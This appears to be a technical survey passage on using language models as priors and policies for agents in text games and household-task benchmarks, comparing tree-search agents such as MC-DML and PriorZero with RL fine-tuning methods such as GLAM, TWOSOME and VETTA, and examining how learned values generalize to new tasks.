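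$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

With 16 commands and *c* = 1, the strength falls from 0.12 after 25 simulations to 0.035 after 800. Under the KL rule, a designer has to lower α by hand as evidence accumulates. pUCT lowers the strength automatically, but only within one search. The next search starts from the same prior unless the model has changed.

The penalty in pUCT measures the divergence of the prior from the policy, while the KL rule measures the divergence of the policy from the prior. Both shift probability towards the same best command as the penalty weakens, but at different rates. For example, if three commands have priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and Q-values of 0, 0 and 1, a penalty strength of 1 gives the best command a probability of 10% under pUCT's penalty and 2.7% under the KL rule. At a strength of 0.1, the probabilities are 90% and 99.6%.

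The exploration constant *c* also sets how strongly the prior influences the search. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a very large *c* makes the search reproduce its prior, and a *c* near 0 makes it follow the value estimates greedily. Raising *c* makes the search try an unlikely command sooner, but the command's share of the visits is still only about equal to its prior probability.

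With few simulations, visit counts only roughly approximate the penalized policy. In a search of 25 simulations, each command's share of visits is a multiple of 4%, so a command that should get 1% gets either 0% or at least 4%. Grill and colleagues argue for computing the penalized policy directly in such cases, and *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that Newton's method does this efficiently.

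### MC-DML at the trap door

Shi and colleagues built MC-DML, an agent that uses pUCT with a prior from GPT-3.5. It runs its simulations in the game itself, which it can restore to an earlier position. At each node, the model reads the in-trial memory (the previous observation, the last command and the current observation) and the list of valid commands, then picks the command "most worth exploring".

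A second memory changes the prior during the search. When a simulated game ends in failure, GPT-3.5 writes one sentence of advice based on the record. The prompts for later simulations from the same root include up to three of these sentences, so the probabilities shift at every node.

Shi and colleagues show the effect in the living room of *Zork I*, where the search had seven commands available. Opening the trap door soon leads to 25 points and then to death in the dark. The table covers four of the commands.

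| Command | Average return without advice | Average return with advice | Visits with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| open trap | 13.02 | 4.41 | 21 |
| open case | 9.92 | 11.41 | 39 |
| take sword | 8.38 | 9.31 | 27 |
| take lantern | 12.66 | 14.26 | 252 |

Without advice, "open trap" led by 0.36 points, and the agent opened the trap door and got stuck. When the prompt included advice such as "Ensure you have a light source before entering dark areas", the search spent 252 of 350 simulations on the lantern.

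The probabilities that Shi and colleagues report alongside these visit counts can't have produced the counts on their own. "Turn on lantern" has a prior of 0.17 and only three visits. With their *c* of 50, its bonus is about 40, far above the score of any other command. Most likely, its prior was much lower for most of the search and rose when the advice came in.

Their settings give unlikely commands a reasonable chance of being tried. In pUCT, the value gap matters only relative to *c*. Here that ratio is 25/50 = 0.5, so the waiting times in the right-hand column of the earlier table apply roughly to the trap door. With 15 commands and their softmax temperature of 5, even a command missing from the model's top tokens has a prior of nearly 5%. The search tries it after about 130 simulations, well within the budget of 750 (50 per valid command). At a temperature of 1, the search might not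 try the same command for more than 100 million simulations.

### Nine games and what the memories add

Shi and colleagues ran MC-DML three times on each of nine Jericho games, giving it the list of valid commands each time. PUCT-RL uses the same kind of search, with a prior that a network learns from its own play. MC-LAVE-RL adds a bonus for commands similar in meaning to those that have worked well.

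| Game | Maximum | GPT-3.5 alone | PUCT-RL | MC-LAVE-RL | MC-DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zork I* | 350 | 0 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| *Deephome* | 300 | 1 | 28.6 | 35 | 67 |
| *Ludicorp* | 150 | 4 | 18 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| *Pentari* | 70 | 5 | 64 | 68 | 70 |
| *Detective* | 360 | 30 | 322 | 330 | 346.7 |
| *Library* | 30 | 6 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| *Balances* | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| *Temple* | 35 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
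| *Ztuu* | 100 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 23.7 |

MC-DML averages 42% of the maximum score, compared with 38% for MC-LAVE-RL and 9% for GPT-3.5 alone. The two learning agents needed four rounds of search and training to reach their scores, while MC-DML used search without training. About two thirds of MC-DML's lead over MC-LAVE-RL comes from *Deephome* and *Ztuu*.

The ablations show that the language model contributes little to MC-DML's lead in *Ztuu*. By default, MC-DML searches 10 steps ahead and extends this to 30 if it finds no reward. The table compares this with a fixed search depth.

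| Variant | *Zork I* | *Deephome* | *Detective* | *Ztuu* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MC-DML | 48.7 | 67.0 | 346.7 | 23.7 |
| Fixed depth | 48.0 | 67.4 | 334.0 | 7.8 |
| Fixed depth, no advice | 38.0 | 64.3 | 323.3 | 7.0 |
| Fixed depth, no advice or history | 31.7 | 51.0 | 320.0 | 6.3 |

The last row is closest to a plain action prior, since the model sees only the current observation. This prior scored 31.7 on *Zork I*, no better than the 31.9 that PUCT-RL's first search reached before any training. In that game, the whole gain from the language model came from the history and the advice. But on *Deephome*, the plain prior scored 51.0, well above the 28.6 of the fully trained PUCT-RL.

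### LLM-MCTS

An earlier agent, LLM-MCTS, keeps its prior fixed throughout. Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, designed it for household tasks where the agent has to find objects it can't see. The language model supplies a belief about the hidden parts of the house, such as which cupboard probably holds the apple, and the search runs its simulations in worlds that fit this belief. The model also supplies the prior for pUCT, and they mix this prior with a uniform distribution so that every action keeps some probability. The example run in *llm mcts*, their published code, uses 100 simulations and an exploration constant of 24.

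Shi and colleagues argue that a fixed prior suits household chores, where common sense is usually right, but not games with surprises. They didn't run LLM-MCTS on Jericho. The nearest test is their own agent without advice, which scores 10 points lower than the full agent on *Zork I* and 3 points lower on *Deephome*. This supports their argument more strongly on *Zork I*.

### PriorZero

MC-DML needs a game that it can save and restore hundreds of times per move. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the game with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts the next situation and the reward from the current situation and a command. The network comes from an existing agent, UniZero, which searches in the same way but without a language model. The network also outputs a policy and a value estimate, so the search needs no random rollouts.

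The world model represents predicted situations as lists of numbers, and a language model can't read those. Xiong and colleagues therefore use the language model only at the root, where a real observation exists. The root prior is a weighted average:

$$p_{root}(a) = (1-w)\,\pi_{WM}(a) + w\,p_{LM}(a)$$

The mixing weight *w* is 0.5. Deeper nodes use only the world model's policy, so the agent queries the language model once per move, regardless of the number of simulations. To get the prior, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first writes an analysis of the situation without naming a choice. The program then scores each valid command by its average token log-probability.

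In one example from *Detective*, the agent has been walking back and forth between a hallway and an empty closet to the north. The world model gives "north" 59% and "west" 24%, while the language model gives "west" 95% and "north" 2%. The average is 59.5% for "west" and 30.5% for "north", so the search concentrates on "west", which is the way out. With averaging, a command also keeps at least half of the probability that either policy gives it, so neither policy can rule out a command that the other favors.

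That half may still be too little. With 25 simulations per move, the constants of the worked example, and a favored command with a value of 0.5, another command needs a root prior of about 12% to be tried even once. If the language model assigns that command zero probability, the world model must assign it about 25%.

The two models train in turn, with 2,000 updates to the world model on stored play followed by 200 PPO updates to the language model. The PPO advantage comes from the world model. It is the sum of the rewards over the next few steps and the estimated value of the resulting state, minus the estimated value of the starting state. A small KL penalty keeps the language model near its original version.

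Half of the training signal, however, is a reward of 1 for correct formatting. With this reward added, PPO raises the probability of any well-formatted command whose normalized advantage is above −1. If the advantages are roughly normally distributed, that covers about five commands in six, so training also favors most bad commands, only less strongly than good ones.

### PriorZero in Jericho

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero on four games, with three random seeds and about 50,000 game steps per run. PriorZero reached high scores much earlier in *Acorn Court* and *Omniquest*. In *Detective*, UniZero led at first but PriorZero overtook it, and in *Zork I* PriorZero finished higher. The paper shows these scores only as curves. *One Model for All Tasks* (Pu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports UniZero scores of 10 on *Acorn Court*, 10 on *Omniquest*, 295 on *Detective* and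 44 on *Zork I*, so search without a language model was already close to MC-DML's 48.7 on *Zork I*.

They also tracked the entropy of the root visits in *Zork I*, which is 0 if all simulations go to one command and largest if they spread evenly. PriorZero's entropy was lower than UniZero's early in training and higher later, while its score stayed ahead. They conclude that the prior first focuses the search and later keeps it from following the world model's mistaken preferences. Some of the later rise may reflect disagreement between the two policies being averaged, because if each is 95% certain of a different command, their average is split almost evenly between those commands.

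The ablations on *Detective* and *Zork I* test the parts of the design:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Frozen language model | Helps early, especially in *Zork I*, then levels off at a lower score |
| Language model updated from the start | Mediocre in *Detective*, collapses in *Zork I* |
| No written analysis before the choice | Training fails with numerical errors |
| No tree search | Collapses in both games |
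| Model with 7 billion parameters | Faster and better in *Zork I*, less stable in *Detective* |

Performance with the frozen prior plateaus because the mixing weight is fixed. However good the world model becomes, half of the root prior still comes from a language model that has learned nothing about the game. Updating the language model too early fails because the untrained world model's value estimates are noise, and training on them destroys the useful preferences the language model started with.

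Xiong and colleagues ran the failed variants, including the frozen prior, with only one seed. One seed is enough to show a complete collapse, but it leaves the size of the frozen prior's plateau uncertain.

A weight that changes with the situation could reduce the frozen prior's problem. The PriorZero code includes this option, but Xiong and colleagues didn't use it in their main experiments. As printed, its formula gives the language model the most weight when the world model's policy has the lowest entropy, meaning it is most certain. An inexperienced agent needs the opposite, with the prior counting most when the policy is uncertain.

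### PriorZero in BabyAI

The BabyAI experiment trains one agent on 18 levels of the grid world. The server plans paths and offers actions such as "go to red ball 1", which a language model can judge more easily than the single turns and steps of BabyAI-Text. PriorZero, here with the 7-billion-parameter model, reached an average return of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for UniZero, again with three seeds.

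The clearest gain is on the SynthLoc level, whose instructions describe places with phrases such as "next to". UniZero scored 0 there and PriorZero scored 0.96. That difference alone should add 0.05 to the gap between the averages over all 18 levels, but the measured gap is only 0.03. If the figures are comparable, UniZero was slightly ahead on average across the other 17 levels. Yet Xiong and colleagues report only one level where UniZero did better, and several where PriorZero led by 5 to 13 points. The figures for single levels come from two seeds, which may explain part of the mismatch.

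The fine-tuned language model also played without the world model or the search. It did well on easy levels but scored about 0 on several that require a sequence of subgoals, where the full agent scored at least 0.90.

### What the search costs

MC-DML runs 50 simulations, each about 10 steps deep, for each of 16 commands in *Zork I*. One move therefore takes about 8,000 game steps, and a game of 50 moves takes 400,000. Kim and Hwang give the same estimate in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*. PriorZero uses an eighth as many steps, 50,000, but each run occupies four high-end H200 graphics processors for about 35 hours.

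The agent of Kim and Hwang, GLoW, uses 1,000 game steps and costs $4 to $6 per run in model fees. It has no Q-values and no numerical prior. Its two "world models" are notes that GPT-4.1 mini writes about past play. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It keeps the five highest-scoring records, and the model describes which places earned points and which look promising but blocked.
2. The model uses this analysis to choose a stored situation, and the agent replays the commands that lead there.
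3. The agent explores from that point three times, for up to 50 steps each. After each attempt, the model compares the records and notes which commands made the difference.

The next table compares GLoW with three other agents. ReAct uses the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, to play 20 separate games without these notes. XTX does not use a language model as a prior. It learns to imitate its best games and explores from where they end.

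| Agent | Game steps | *Zork I* | *Deephome* | *Detective* | *Pentari* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-DML | about 400,000 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 346.7 | 70.0 |
| ReAct | 1,000 | 48.3 | 11.0 | 113.3 | 30.0 |
| GLoW | 1,000 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 310.0 | 30.0 |
| XTX | 800,000 | 103.4 | 77.7 | 312.2 | 49.6 |

GLoW beat MC-DML on eight of ten games, but the comparison favors GLoW because it uses a newer model and Kim and Hwang score their agents by the highest score reached at any point in the run. These differences matter a lot, since ReAct scored 48.3 on *Zork I* in Kim and Hwang's tests, while GPT-3.5 playing alone scored 0 in Shi and colleagues' tests. Memorized maps probably explain little of the improvement, because GPT-4.1 mini correctly answered only 10.9% of 230 questions about routes between places in *Zork I* when Kim and Hwang asked it without showing it the game.

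GLoW's design clearly helps in *Ludicorp*, where GLoW scored 73.7 and a version without its main components scored 22.0. In *Pentari*, none of the five language-model agents that Kim and Hwang ran averaged more than 30 points, while MC-DML reached the maximum score of 70 in all three of its runs.

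## Fine-tuning the model by reinforcement learning

PriorZero updates its language model from rewards but still uses a world model and a tree search for every decision. A simpler design drops both and uses the language model as the whole policy, so its original preferences serve as a prior only at the start of training.

### GLAM

GLAM, the method of Carta and colleagues, trains a version of Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters to act in BabyAI-Text. It repeats these steps:

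1. The program writes a prompt with the six possible commands, the goal, the last three observations and the last two commands.
2. The model scores each command by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws a command and issues it.
4. A value head, a small network attached to the model's internal layers, estimates the expected return from the same prompt.
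5. After a batch of steps, the program computes advantages from the rewards and the value estimates. PPO then updates the whole model and the value head.

The agent practiced a mix of tasks, such as picking up an object or unlocking a door, in rooms with eight irrelevant objects. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same network with only its word embeddings pretrained still succeeded less than 20% of the time after 1.5 million steps, as did DRRN.

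Before training, Flan-T5 solved 11% of the mixed tasks, while random choice solved 15%, so GLAM's lead did not come from playing well at the start. But Flan-T5 already favored relevant commands. Carta and colleagues varied the command list for the task of going to an object, which requires only turning left or right and moving forward. After 50,000 steps, GLAM was about level with the next best agent when the list held only those three commands, and 35 points ahead when it also held six useless ones, such as "sleep" and "think".

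Another variant kept the pretrained network but replaced word-by-word scoring with a new output layer that gives each command a single score. It retained the model's knowledge of language but not its initial preferences among commands, and it needed about 250,000 steps to overtake networks without pretraining. Carta and colleagues suspect that the model's last layer stores information in a form suited to predicting words, which the new output layer must first learn to decode.

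Training can also remove a wrong preference quickly. In one test prompt, the goal is a green ball two steps to the agent's left, and the untrained model strongly prefers a wrong command. The agent learned to turn left in fewer than a hundred updates. But it never learned to open locked doors reliably, which requires fetching a key of the right color and then using the command "toggle".

### TWOSOME and the occupied cutting board

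Tan and colleagues' TWOSOME applies nearly the same loop to a larger model, LLaMA-7B, and to more meaningful commands, such as "chop the tomato". It keeps LLaMA's weights frozen and trains low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices, with 4.2 million parameters. The adapters start at zero, so the initial policy is exactly LLaMA's.

LLaMA's probabilities don't reflect the kitchen's rule that a cutting board holds only one item. Tan and colleagues report that when the agent holds the raw lettuce and the chopped tomato is on the first board, LLaMA with word normalization gives the first board 19.7% and the free second board 21.8%. The prompt doesn't mention the tomato's position, because the agent observes only part of the kitchen, so it gives the model no basis for preferring one board. Training can still teach the model a habit, such as putting the tomato on the first board and the lettuce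 on the second, as the trained agent does in its recorded game.

The next table gives success rates before and after training, along with those of a small network trained by PPO from scratch. The last two tasks are in VirtualHome, a simulated house.

| Task | LLaMA-7B untrained | PPO from scratch | TWOSOME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 0% | 100% | 100% |
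| Heating a pancake | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Watching television with snacks | 45% | 33% | 100% |

In the television task, an agent carrying both the chips and the milk has no free hand for the switch, so it must learn to put something down first. The small network managed this in one of three runs, and only after Tan and colleagues removed all unrelated actions from its list.

TWOSOME learned the best policies for the two salads from 10,000 and 80,000 samples. The small network needed more than 500,000 steps on the harder salad and, according to Tan and colleagues, still settled on a less efficient routine. It nevertheless trained far faster and used far less computation, because each of its steps required so little. Fine-tuning on the household tasks barely affected LLaMA's general abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 33% to 32% after one task and to 30% after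 the other.

### Commands the policy never tries

PPO learns from the commands that the agent has actually issued. For a single decision with a separate score *z* for each command, the average effect of an update on a command's score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a|o)\,A(o,a)$$

where *A* is the advantage. A command with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of 1 gets an average push of 0.5, and a command with the same advantage and a probability of 0.001 gets 0.001. This small push doesn't arrive a little at a time. The agent gets nothing until it happens to issue the command, and then gets one large push.

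A typical ALFWorld run in 2026 has 150 updates of 128 games, or 19,200 games. Suppose every game passes once through a situation that needs a particular command. If the model initially gives the command a probability of 0.001, the agent will issue it about 19 times in the whole run, which may be enough to learn from. At 0.00001, there is an 83% chance that the agent never issues it.

An untried command can still become more likely. Penalizing the commands the agent did try lowers their probabilities and raises those of the others. Because the model uses the same parameters in every situation, learning to open one drawer also makes it more likely to open others. Both effects require some reward or penalty. ALFWorld gives a reward only at the end of a game, so the starting policy has to win a few games before fine-tuning can improve it. Qwen2.5 models initially win about 4% of games at 1.5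 billion parameters and 15% at 7 billion, which would give roughly 5 and 19 wins in the first 128 games.

A better starting policy leads to a better final one. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) reports that training with GRPO reached 78% to 84% on ALFWorld when it started from ordinary models, and 91% to 94% when it started from models that had first learned to imitate expert games. Imitation alone gave only about 80%.

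The starting distribution can also lead an agent to avoid good situations. With LLaMA's uncorrected scores, an agent that has picked up a raw tomato serves it 31% of the time and loses 0.1 points. Tan and colleagues suggest that after several such losses the agent may learn not to pick up the tomato. In the tomato salad task, one of the three runs with uncorrected scores ended at 0%.

### Greedy exploration

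*LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) uses multi-armed bandits to measure how well language models explore. In its version, a player has 50 turns to press buttons with different, unknown average payoffs. The task requires no planning, so the player only has to balance trying new buttons against pressing the best one so far.

The models were Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and the results are averages over 64 bandits. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them at least once, and the two larger models tried 65%. None tried many new buttons after the first ten turns. When the models didn't write out their reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about 25%. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%.

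The models know how to explore but often don't act on that knowledge. Schmied and colleagues asked the largest one to compute the scores of UCB, a standard rule that adds a bonus for rarely tried options, and then to act on them. In 87% of cases, it correctly identified the button that UCB would choose. But in 64% of those cases it pressed the best button among those it had already tried, and it pressed the one it had just identified in only about a quarter.

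The smallest model also tends to repeat itself. When its history contained only repetitions of one button, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, even if the payoff was low. Agents in text games face the same risk, because their prompts usually include their recent commands.

Schmied and colleagues then improved the two smaller models' payoffs by fine-tuning them for 30,000 updates, using PPO and a KL penalty with the original model as the prior. The 2-billion-parameter model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates than before training, but by the end it tried about half of the ten, 12 percentage points more than before training. The early drop fits the formula above, since reward first strengthens the choices that the model already makes. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried button during training raised the share of buttons tried to 70%. Making the models try every button once also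 improved their results considerably, so they use information better than they gather it.

Trained agents also waste moves in ALFWorld, a text game much more complex than a bandit. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained with GiGPO, a common method, with one trained to explore more widely. Over the same 128 games, the second agent visited more places, returned to old ones less often and needed 12.5 steps on average instead of 14.7. Little of this difference came from finding the target object sooner. In games where both agents found it, they took 4.19 and 4.46 steps to find it.

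### ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld in 2026

Most recent agents do not score every command as GLAM does. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) uses an ALFWorld prompt that lists the admissible actions and has the model reason step by step before naming one. As with any free-text method, one query yields a command but no explicit distribution over commands. Training now changes the reasoning as well as the choice of command.

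This makes it harder to work out what earned the reward, because a single game can contain thousands of tokens. GRPO plays the same task several times and gives every step of a game the same credit, depending on whether the game went better than the others. GiGPO also compares different actions taken in the same situation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a value network that estimates an advantage for each whole response and for each token in it. The credit for token *j* of response *k* is

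$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

The bar marks the average over the response, and α here is the weight of the token-level term, not the prior strength. In one game, the agent has to look at a book under a lamp. It uses three commands to go to a desk, pick up the book and switch on the lamp, and the responses get 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88 respectively. The word "desklamp" in the last response gets an extra 0.42, for a total of 2.30.

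The table shows success rates for agents based on Qwen2.5. In WebShop, success means a purchase that meets every requirement. Reflexion involves no training.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B | ScienceWorld, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.1% | 14.8% | 5.2% | 7.8% | – |
| Reflexion | 21.8% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 28.8% | – |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
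| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% | 40.2% |
| VETTA | 91.9% | 95.5% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 52.2% |

Training from reward clearly works, raising the 7-billion-parameter model from 15% to more than 90% on ALFWorld. VETTA's lead over other trained agents is less certain. With the larger model, Turn-PPO, which gives credit only to whole responses, finished one or two points behind VETTA, at 94.3% on ALFWorld and 50.7% on ScienceWorld. The ALFWorld test has 140 tasks, so each is worth 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues' error margins come from sampling the same trained model three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

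VETTA's results also depend on α. On WebShop, the smaller model scored 73.8% with α = 3 but 59.7% with α = 1, which is below GiGPO. On ALFWorld, α = 1 did better, with 91.9% against 79.8% for α = 3. Someone applying VETTA to a new environment would have to train several agents to find the right α.

By November 2026, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) had raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ALFWorld score to 96.1%, which leaves little room for improvement. ScienceWorld is still hard. VETTA completes 52% of the tasks there, but its average score is only 25.9. If a completed task scores 100, the failed ones average about −55. The simulator gives negative scores only to some failures, so in many of these games the agent probably made a damaging mistake rather than just running out of moves.

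### How much practice it takes

The next table sets the trained models beside agents from earlier sections that keep the language model frozen.

| Agent | Language model | Environment | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLAM | Flan-T5, 780M, trained | BabyAI-Text | 250,000 steps | 80% success |
| TWOSOME | LLaMA-7B, trained | Overcooked, harder salad | 80,000 samples | 100% success |
| VETTA | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | ALFWorld | 19,200 games, at most 960,000 steps | 95.5% success |
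| VETTA | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | WebShop | 19,200 games, at most 288,000 steps | 76.0% success |
| DQN-Prior | Qwen-1.5 7B, frozen | ALFWorld, 28 tasks | 1,000 games | 62% success |
| JitRL | Gemini 2.5 Flash, frozen | *Zork I* | 50 games, at most 3,000 steps | 53 of 350 points |

On ALFWorld, fine-tuning appears to need far more games in total than DQN-Prior but fewer per task. DQN-Prior played about 36 games for each of its 28 tasks, and its score is for those same tasks. VETTA played each of ALFWorld's 3,553 training tasks about five times, if its games were spread evenly, and its score is for new tasks in familiar rooms. Fine-tuning also produces one policy that can handle all six types of chore.

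A stronger frozen model can make up for the lack of fine-tuning. SLINVIT reaches 97% on ALFWorld this way, but it relies on copies of the environment and a hand-checked measure of progress.

Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computing time. *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two H100 graphics processors per run for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and four for one with 7 billion. Chen and colleagues' timings imply about 8.5 minutes per update for the smaller model on ALFWorld, or roughly 21 hours for a full run. The value network takes less than 4% of that time because it keeps only 2 of the original model's 28 layers. With all 28, the run would be longer and the value network would take about a quarter of it. The agent's success rate was also lower with all 28 layers.

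## New tasks in a familiar environment

If an agent that combines a frozen language model with learned values does badly on a new task, either part could be the cause. The language model was not trained in the environment, so unless its pretraining text described the tasks, the training tasks are as new to it as the held-out ones. Its score without the learned values therefore roughly measures how hard each set of tasks is. The values are learned only from the training tasks and may not transfer to new ones.

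### One Q-network, several language models

Yan and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld's pick-and-place tasks, in which the agent finds an object and puts it somewhere else. They trained the Q-network of DQN-Prior with five proposals per step from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5. They then kept the network fixed and varied the tasks, the language model and the number of proposals *k*. At *k* = 1 the agent has only one proposal, so the Q-values have no influence and the score is that of the language model alone.

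The table gives the success rates of five language models and their sizes in billions of parameters. The paper is from 2024, and all five models are small by current standards.

| Proposing model | Alone, training tasks | Alone, held-out tasks | *k* = 5 with Q-values, training tasks | *k* = 5 with Q-values, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 0% | 0% | 35% | 8% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 19% | 4% | 62% | 38% |
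| LLaMA-3 8B | 4% | 13% | 62% | 42% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 19% | 16% | 65% | 54% |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 35% | 33% | 77% | 50% |
| Average | 15% | 13% | 60% | 38% |

Between the training tasks and the held-out tasks, the 32B model's score with the prior alone barely changes, while its combined score falls by 27 points. The 7B model's prior falls from 19% to 4%, but LLaMA-3's rises, and the average over the five models is almost the same on both sets. The held-out tasks are therefore about as hard as the training tasks for a model that has trained on neither, and most of the 22-point fall in the average combined score comes from the Q-values. The Q-values still add 25 points to the language model's own score on the held-out tasks, compared with 45 on the training tasks.

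The test is small. Yan and colleagues describe 28 training tasks and 26 held-out ones, but almost all the rates they report are multiples of 1/26 for the training tasks and 1/24 for the held-out ones, which suggests one game on each of 26 training tasks and 24 held-out tasks. One game is then worth about four percentage points. The 7B prior won five games on the training tasks and one on the held-out tasks. If the two sets were equally hard, chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in nine. The 32B model with Q-values dropped from 20 wins to 12, and chance would produce a drop at least that large about one time in twenty.

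The combined score is lower on the held-out tasks for all five models and every *k* above 1. It is also lower with the Q-network of CQL-Prior, which learned from recorded games. With that network, the average at *k* = 5 drops from 69% to 47%. This consistency is better evidence than any single row, but the comparisons are not independent because they all use the same few tasks.

### More proposals and other models

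The next table shows the effect of *k* on DQN-Prior, averaged over the five language models.

| Proposals *k* | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 15% | 60% | 71% | 61% |
| Held-out tasks | 13% | 38% | 42% | 39% |

On the training tasks, every model did better with 10 proposals than with 5, but worse again with 15. Yan and colleagues suggest that a very long list includes commands the Q-network never learned to judge, since it trained with only five proposals at a time. A wrong estimate for just one of these commands can then determine which command the agent picks.

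On the held-out tasks, proposing more than five commands barely helped. If missing commands were the main problem, ten proposals should have helped much more than five. More likely, the first five often already include a good command, but the Q-network ranks another one higher. This evidence is indirect, because each useful extra proposal may come with several bad ones that the Q-network ranks above it.

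The Q-network also works with language models it wasn't trained with. Qwen-1.5 4B can't solve any of these tasks alone, but it solves 35% of the training tasks when the Q-network chooses among its proposals. Yan and colleagues suggest that a developer could train the Q-network with a large language model and then run it with a small one on the user's own device. The held-out results make this less attractive, because the 4B model won only two games with five proposals and 29% with fifteen. Switching to a larger model is more promising, since replacing the 7B model with the 14B one raised the held-out score from 38% to 54% without retraining.

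### Knowing where the phone is

The scores on the training tasks probably overstate the Q-network's general skill. ALFWorld is deterministic, so a hidden object should be in the same place whenever a game restarts. DQN-Prior played each training task about 36 times, which is enough to learn that one particular drawer holds the phone. That knowledge doesn't help in another game, so the score would be lower there even if everything general that the Q-network had learned, such as putting an object down only at its destination, carried over perfectly.

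*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, shows that ALFWorld's rules are easy to learn and that much of what is new in each game is where the objects are. They trained a model to predict the environment's next message. On held-out data, its prediction was exactly right for 99.7% of the messages that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

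Values can carry over well if they come from enough games. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with PPO on games from ALFWorld's full set of 3,553, together with a critic, or value network. They then tested the critic on 274 new games:

1. The policy proposed four actions at each step.
2. The program tried each different action for one step in a copy of the game.
3. The critic estimated the chance of winning from each resulting situation.
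4. The agent took the action with the highest estimate.

This method resembles DQN-Prior with four proposals. It won 70.4% of the games, compared with 56.9% when the agent took the most frequent of the four proposals. Neither the policy nor the critic had trained on these games.

When two actions differed in their measured chance of success, the critic ranked them correctly only 57% of the time. This rose to 71% in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates were furthest apart. In 12 pairs, one action led to a win in all three trial continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of these correctly. So on new tasks, the learned values are mainly useful for the few choices that decide whether the game is won.

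It is less clear how many different games an agent needs. Gao and colleagues trained two agents with GRPO after a shared warm-up, with the same number of games played in total. One practiced on about 480 different games, with eight attempts at each, and won 59.5% of the new games. The other practiced on about 960, with four attempts at each, and won 54.4%. These are single runs, so the difference may be noise, but doubling the variety clearly didn't help much. Plain PPO, trained on all 3,553 games, won 63.5%. The method that Gao and colleagues propose, which adds the predicted results of untried actions to the training signal, won 87.5% after training on only 43% of the games. Once an agent has several hundred games to practice on, how much it learns from each seems to matter more than how many there are. The experiments don't show what happens between 28 games and a few hundred.

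### Familiar rooms and new rooms

ALFWorld has two standard test sets, "seen" and "unseen", named for whether the rooms are familiar. Both contain only new tasks, so a "seen" score corresponds to a held-out score in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues pool the two sets, 140 games in familiar rooms and 134 in new ones, so their score of 87.5% can't show whether new rooms are harder.

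In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report results separately for familiar and new rooms, with 420 test games in each set. Their policy is the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Before training, it won 7.6% of the games in familiar rooms and 4.8% in new ones, so the second set may be slightly harder even for a model that has trained in neither. The table shows the results after 60 and 150 training updates. DM-PRM is their addition to existing training methods.

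| Training method | 60 updates, familiar rooms | 60 updates, new rooms | 150 updates, familiar rooms | 150 updates, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.1% | 26.4% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| GiGPO | 44.3% | 36.7% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 72.1% | 82.9% | 90.0% | 92.9% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 80.7% | 87.1% | 91.3% | 93.5% |

Halfway through training, the agents without DM-PRM were 8 to 11 points worse in new rooms. By the end, the gap had nearly closed. The figures for 60 updates come from one run each, but both methods show the same pattern. It makes sense if an agent first learns habits that suit its training rooms and only later learns ones that work anywhere.

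The agents with DM-PRM did better in new rooms than in familiar ones. After each game, a separate model scores each step on whether it made progress, and training favors the steps with high scores. In ALFWorld, the scoring prompt includes an explicit instruction to lower the score for returning to a searched place without a reason. Training therefore rewards a way of searching that doesn't depend on the room. In one test, the agents had to put a hot cup in a cabinet in a new room. The agent trained with GRPO and DM-PRM looked in one unsearched place after another until it found a cup, heated it and finished in nine steps. The GiGPO agent visited six places and then moved among them until it ran out of its 50 steps.

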